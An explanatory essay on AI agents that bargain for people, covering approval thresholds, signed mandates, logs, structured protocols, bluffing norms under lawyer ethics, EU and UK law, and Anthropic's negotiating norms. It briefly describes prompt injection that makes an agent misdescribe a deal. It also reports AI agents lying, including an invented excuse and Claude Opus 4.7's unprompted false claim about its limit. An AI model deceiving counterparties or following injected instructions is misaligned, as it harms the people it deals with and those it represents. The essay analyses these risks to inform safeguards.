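A five-minute review costs $5 if the principal's time is worth $60 an hour. If a weak agent overpays by 2% on average and a review recovers half of that, the principal should review purchases above $500.

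A seller who knows the threshold can split a large order into several $450 orders, so the principal also needs a cap on total spending. If the approval screen contains only the agent's summary, an agent controlled by an injected instruction may misdescribe the deal. Showing prices of similar goods from another source would help the principal notice the misdescription.

### False claims about offers and authority

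A buyer's agent can ignore claims that come without proof. Honest sellers then need a way to prove what they say, or the agent will ignore useful information too. For example, a dealer who offers $8,700 for the car could sign the offer digitally, so that anyone can check that it came from him and that nobody has altered it.

A signature proves who made an offer, but not that they intend to honor it. A friend of the seller could sign a generous offer and never pay. Signed offers can also reveal too much. If a dealer has offered $8,000, showing that offer to the buyer reveals the lowest price the seller would accept. Sellers will therefore show only strong offers, and a seller who shows nothing may have a weak offer or none.

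#### Signed mandates

A mandate authorizes someone to act for a principal within set limits. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who's Consenting?*, explains how eIDAS 2, Europe's updated digital identity rules, could allow a mandate to be held in an electronic wallet. For example, a merchant could check a certificate stating that an agent may spend up to €100 on behalf of a named person.

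This protects the merchant from a principal who later denies having authorized the purchase. It also protects the principal. Rida explains that in most European civil law, a deal that exceeds the agent's mandate generally doesn't bind the principal. The main exception is apparent authority, where the circumstances made the agent seem authorized.

However, the certificate reveals the spending limit, so a merchant who sees a €100 limit may ask for €100. The principal can avoid this by authorizing more than they want to spend and keeping the real limit in private code, but then the certificate gives less protection against overspending.

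A mandate could also make hard bargaining more effective. Schelling's commitment tactic requires proof that a negotiator is bound by a limit, and a mandate could show the seller that the buyer's agent may not pay more than, for example, $8,050. But the buyer can issue a new mandate five minutes later, so the seller should treat the limit as firm only if something prevents this.

#### Logs

A log records the messages, the offers and the private limit in force when the agent sent them. After a dispute, an investigator could compare what the agent said about its limit with the limit in its instructions. This is an advantage over human bargaining, where the negotiator may never have written down the true limit.

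The party that lied usually holds the relevant record and could alter it. To make such changes detectable, the agents could exchange cryptographic hashes of their logs when the deal closes. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing the file changes the hash. Each side could keep the worst terms it would accept private unless a court or arbitrator asked for the log. Comparing the log with its hash would then show whether anyone had edited it since the deal closed.

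Logs cost little to store but may contain personal information and evidence against the principal. They also expose a lie only when someone suspects one and checks, and a buyer who is happy to pay $9,600 has no reason to ask whether the rival bid was real.

### Negotiators of unequal strength

Verification doesn't help someone who loses to a more skilled negotiator that tells no lies. One possible remedy is to restrict how the two sides bargain, so that skill matters less.

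#### Structured protocols

Agents from different companies increasingly communicate through common standards, including Google's Agent2Agent protocol. These standards specify how to deliver a message but not what makes an offer valid. Albayaydh and Zhao propose adding rules for bargaining. Each offer must contain a turn number, a deadline and a proposed division, and the deadline can't change. A program between the agents checks each message before delivery, returns invalid messages to the sender and flags offers that look like mistakes.

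One proposed warning sign is an offer that is worse for the sender than its previous one. Every ordinary price concession fits that description, so a car sale would trigger the warning constantly. Telling a concession from a mistake requires knowing what the agent got in return.

They tested the system on two small Llama models from Meta, each playing against a copy of itself. The agents divided 100 units of each of two goods. Each agent valued one good twice as much as the other good, and the two agents preferred different goods. Giving each agent all of its preferred good produces the highest total value, and splitting both goods evenly produces 75% of that total. The results below come from 30 negotiations per condition and exclude failed ones.

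| Model | Format | Average share of the best total | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed format | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed format with checks | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed format | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed format with checks | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

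Albayaydh and Zhao emphasize that checking made results less variable with both models, but the change for Scout is so small that it could easily be chance. For the 8B model, the checks mostly reversed an increase in variability that came with the fixed format. The format itself seemed to help Scout find better trades.

The experiment doesn't show that structure protects a weaker negotiator, because both sides always used the same model and the results measure the total rather than how it was split. The authors acknowledge that the checks can't detect manipulation in free text that follows the format, and they did not measure how much delay or computation the checks add. The paper also calls for caution because its reference list includes an entry with an unconfirmed title and a note to verify it before citing.

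Removing free text altogether would block guilt trips and most injected instructions, but it would prevent the seller from mentioning the winter tires if the form has no field for them. It also might not remove a stronger side's advantage, since Chen and Huang's language-model suppliers got higher prices in one condition that allowed only structured offers.

A protocol's theoretical guarantees may also depend on the model that uses it. Albayaydh and Zhao ran an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so a bidder can never do better than to bid its true value. Scout's winning bid matched its true value in all 30 trials, but the 8B model's did so in only one. The 8B model still won every time, and if the others bid honestly, its inaccurate bids cost it nothing. But a firm that changes the model behind its agent should test the agent again, even if the protocol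 stays the same.

#### Disclosure of representation

An agent can disclose that it is software, whom it represents and who pays it. People who know they are dealing with software wouldn't believe an apology like the one in Anthropic's office market, where an agent claimed to be busy moving house. Disclosure also matters to whoever the agent represents, because the firm that supplies a shopping agent may earn more from some sellers than from others. The CMA lists hidden incentives and biased recommendations among the risks of such agents.

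Disclosing that a negotiator is an AI can disadvantage its principal. In the Osaka experiment, people made less generous opening offers to GPT-5.4 than to other people. A website can also block an agent that identifies itself. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent disguised its browsing as human activity. Perplexity disputes the claims, according to Rida.

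Disclosing that a negotiator is an AI does not always help the other party. For example, people in Osaka came to accept low offers from an AI model more readily than from each other.

#### Certification

Project Swap's researchers compare AI agents with human brokers, according to Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*. American stockbrokers must seek the best available price for their clients, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need similar certification and a test of whether they have understood their clients.

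An examiner could test each agent in negotiations with known limits and count how often it leaks information, breaks its limits or makes false statements. The test would need strong and dishonest opponents, because an agent that does well against a copy of itself may still lose to a better one. Developers would have to pay to retest agents after each major update, and principals would probably bear some of that cost.

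A best-price duty is also easier to apply to shares, which have public prices, than to a broken folding bike. The duty is owed to the client, so a seller's agent could meet it by getting $9,900 from a desperate buyer. Certification could guarantee a minimum level of representation, but it wouldn't stop wealthier people from using better agents or protect the counterparty from those agents.

### The dispute over bluffing

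The most obvious standard for an agent's honesty is the one for human negotiators. In the United States, the American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1, which states can adopt, forbids lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of material fact or law to a third person while representing a client.

Comment 2 to the rule narrows what counts as a fact. PLI's *Misrepresenting the Client’s “Bottom Line”* explains that negotiators ordinarily don't treat estimates of price or value, or a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement, as statements of material fact. Under another comment, in the Missouri Supreme Court's *Truthfulness in Statements to Others* (1985), lawyers must be truthful but generally have no duty to tell the other side relevant facts.

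The law firm Stinson discusses a lawyer buying a company for a client who has authorized $15 a share. The lawyer wants to say that $12 is "all I will offer". The wording of Comment 2 would ordinarily permit this statement because it concerns the client's intentions. Claiming that an expert had valued the shares at $10, when the expert had said $15, would be a false statement of fact.

An invented rival bid also crosses that line, since the comment makes no exception for it. ABA Journal's *Rules of the Game* opens with a used-car owner who claims to have a higher offer. The article says people usually expect such posturing when haggling, but it distinguishes ordinary bargaining from what lawyers may do for clients.

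#### The case for the human standard

Supporters of the human standard can argue that a bluff about one's limit deceives nobody who knows that such bluffs are customary. In a column for the District of Columbia Bar, Todd describes negotiation as posturing that often involves some deception. If a human buyer may bluff that $8,500 is his limit, forbidding his agent to do the same seems unfair, especially when the seller or the seller's agent can still bluff.

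A ban on every false statement would also be hard to apply, because models make mistakes and the ban would treat a mistaken agent like a dishonest one. Rule 4.1 avoids this problem for lawyers by covering only false statements they make knowingly. Even with a software agent, a log may show that the prompt contained the true figure but not why the model gave a different one.

#### The case for a ban

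Those who favor a ban can reply that many shoppers don't know the convention, and that an agent can tell thousands of them a day that "this is our lowest price". Lawyers also risk professional discipline and damage to their reputation when they go too far. Software doesn't face these risks, and a clearer rule could partly make up for their absence.

Requiring an agent to be honest also hurts its principal less than it might seem. In the sealed-offer game, the seller does best by asking $8,667 when his limit is $8,000, and this isn't a lie because he doesn't claim that $8,667 is his minimum. An honest agent can ask for the same price and refuse to discuss its limit. It should refuse every time, because refusing only when the truth is inconvenient would reveal the answer.

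A rational buyer would ignore an unsupported claim about the seller's minimum even without a ban. A ban therefore mostly removes the gain from people who believe such claims, which is the gain that most needs justification. A seller with a real offer of $9,000 could also prove it more easily if people could rely on agents' statements.

The human standard seems most defensible when both sides are professionals who know the convention. The case for a ban is stronger in consumer sales.

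#### Anthropic's standard

Claude's Constitution is much closer to a ban on deception. It requires Claude to be honest with the other party in a negotiation, under a general rule that Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with. The rule also covers white lies and technically true statements that create a false impression, but it lets Claude keep a principal's negotiating limit secret.

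Claude should also appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, which would exclude most guilt trips. It should treat the other party's instructions as information, not commands. An agent that reliably did this would resist the injection used in the MIT competition.

These are training goals, and models do not always meet them. In the bread sale, Claude Opus 4.7 made a false claim about its limit even though nobody had told it to lie.

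### What existing law forbids

Rule 4.1 binds lawyers, not software or the companies that run it. But *Continuing Legal Education Written Materials* points out that fraud and contract law also limit negotiators, separately from professional discipline.

#### Misrepresentation and liability

A misrepresentation is, broadly, a false statement of fact that leads the other party to make a contract. If a seller's AI agent falsely says that a garage rebuilt the gearbox last year, the buyer may be able to undo the sale or claim damages. English and American law can let a party undo a contract even when the false statement was an honest mistake, at least if the statement was important enough. The buyer therefore doesn't always have to prove that the software intended to deceive.

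Inventing a rival offer is legally riskier for a seller than lying about its own limit, because the other side often has no right to rely on a stated limit. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), the highest court in Massachusetts allowed a tenant to sue a landlord who had allegedly invented another tenant's offer to get a higher rent.

The principal can't shift the blame to the agent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a customer after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Rida explains that AI agents have no legal personality under European law either, so claims go against the people and companies behind them. A user whose agent exceeded clear instructions may have a claim against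 the company that supplied the agent.

The law is less clear when the target is software. Rida argues that European courts should keep judging consumer deception by its effect on humans. An injected instruction might not fool any human, and a request for a price limit may contain no false statement about the goods. The injured party could still argue fraud, but rules on misleading advertisements may not clearly cover the conduct.

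#### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behavior. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

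The harm threshold probably excludes most haggling. Suppose a dealer's agent invents a rival bid and gets an extra $600 for the car. The bid is deceptive and may change the buyer's decision, but for most people a $600 loss is unlikely to count as significant harm. Pushing someone into a ruinous loan would more likely meet the threshold. The same article bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, subject to the same threshold. A buyer who merely needs a car by Monday probably wouldn't count as vulnerable in this sense.

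Small losses may matter if they add up, since the Act's preamble mentions harms that accumulate over time. It also says that common and lawful commercial practices aren't manipulative in themselves. It's unclear how regulators would treat an agent that takes $20 from each of a million customers.

#### UK consumer law

According to the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026), existing consumer law makes a business responsible for an AI agent as it is for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The CMA advises businesses to test agents before deployment, monitor them with human oversight, fix problems quickly, and tell customers that they are dealing with AI if this might affect their decisions.

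Consumer law covers many more ordinary sales tactics than Article 5 because it does not require significant harm. The CMA considers that an agent is likely to break the law if it steers, pressures or misleads consumers in ways that harm their economic interests. It has acted against websites that made false claims of urgency, so a dealer's agent that invents another buyer to hurry a customer would be taking an obvious risk. The CMA's guidance also covers misleading omissions, which could include silence about a failing gearbox, but it does not discuss bluffing about a seller's lowest price.

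Companies that break consumer law can face fines of up to 10% of their worldwide turnover and may have to compensate consumers. The CMA's guidance isn't legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* notes, but the consumer law behind it is.

#### Who gets protection

| Law | Consumers | Businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation and fraud | Protected | Protected |
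| Article 5 of the EU AI Act | Protected against significant harm | Uncertain, since the ban concerns effects on people's decisions |
| UK consumer law | Protected when dealing with a business | Not protected as customers or suppliers |
| Competition law | Protected against collusion | Protected against collusion |

Article 5 may protect a person who negotiates for a firm, because its wording isn't limited to consumers. The ban is much harder to apply when one firm's software manipulates another's.

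A small supplier that bargains with a large retailer's agent therefore has fewer protections than a shopper, although it may be just as outmatched. The supplier can challenge a false statement of fact, but not a low price or an honest refusal to compromise. Most consumer law also doesn't cover two private individuals who send agents to haggle over a bike, except in their dealings with the companies that supply the agents.

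### Anthropic's work on negotiating norms

In October 2026, the Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about agents that negotiate for people. According to people familiar with the company's thinking, whose accounts NDTV Profit relayed, Anthropic wanted to learn how lawyers represent a client while respecting fair outcomes, and was studying "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests. Anthropic declined to comment.

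One question is how often an agent should consult its user. Another is how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid", a word used by a source Realtid quotes. Anthropic has also considered a signed document that sets out an agent's task and rules. Clubic compares this to a mandate under Article 1984 of the French Civil Code, which lets one person authorize another to act in their name. The comparison isn't exact, because an AI agent isn't a person.

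Rida argues that the ordinary law of agency and online contracts already covers AI agents that transact for people, and the CMA applies the same consumer law to software as to employees. Anthropic's statement in April that the policy and legal frameworks for such agents "simply don't exist yet" is therefore too strong if it means that no law applies. But the law mostly lacks rules for how two agents should treat each other, such as whether one may bluff or has to prove its authority. Clubic observes that the companies that build the agents will set these rules until legislators do.

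Lawyers are a useful model for loyalty to a client, but Anthropic could not copy their honesty rules without weakening the rules it sets for Claude. A lawyer whose client would pay $15 may ordinarily say the client will offer no more than $12, which Claude should not do under its constitution.
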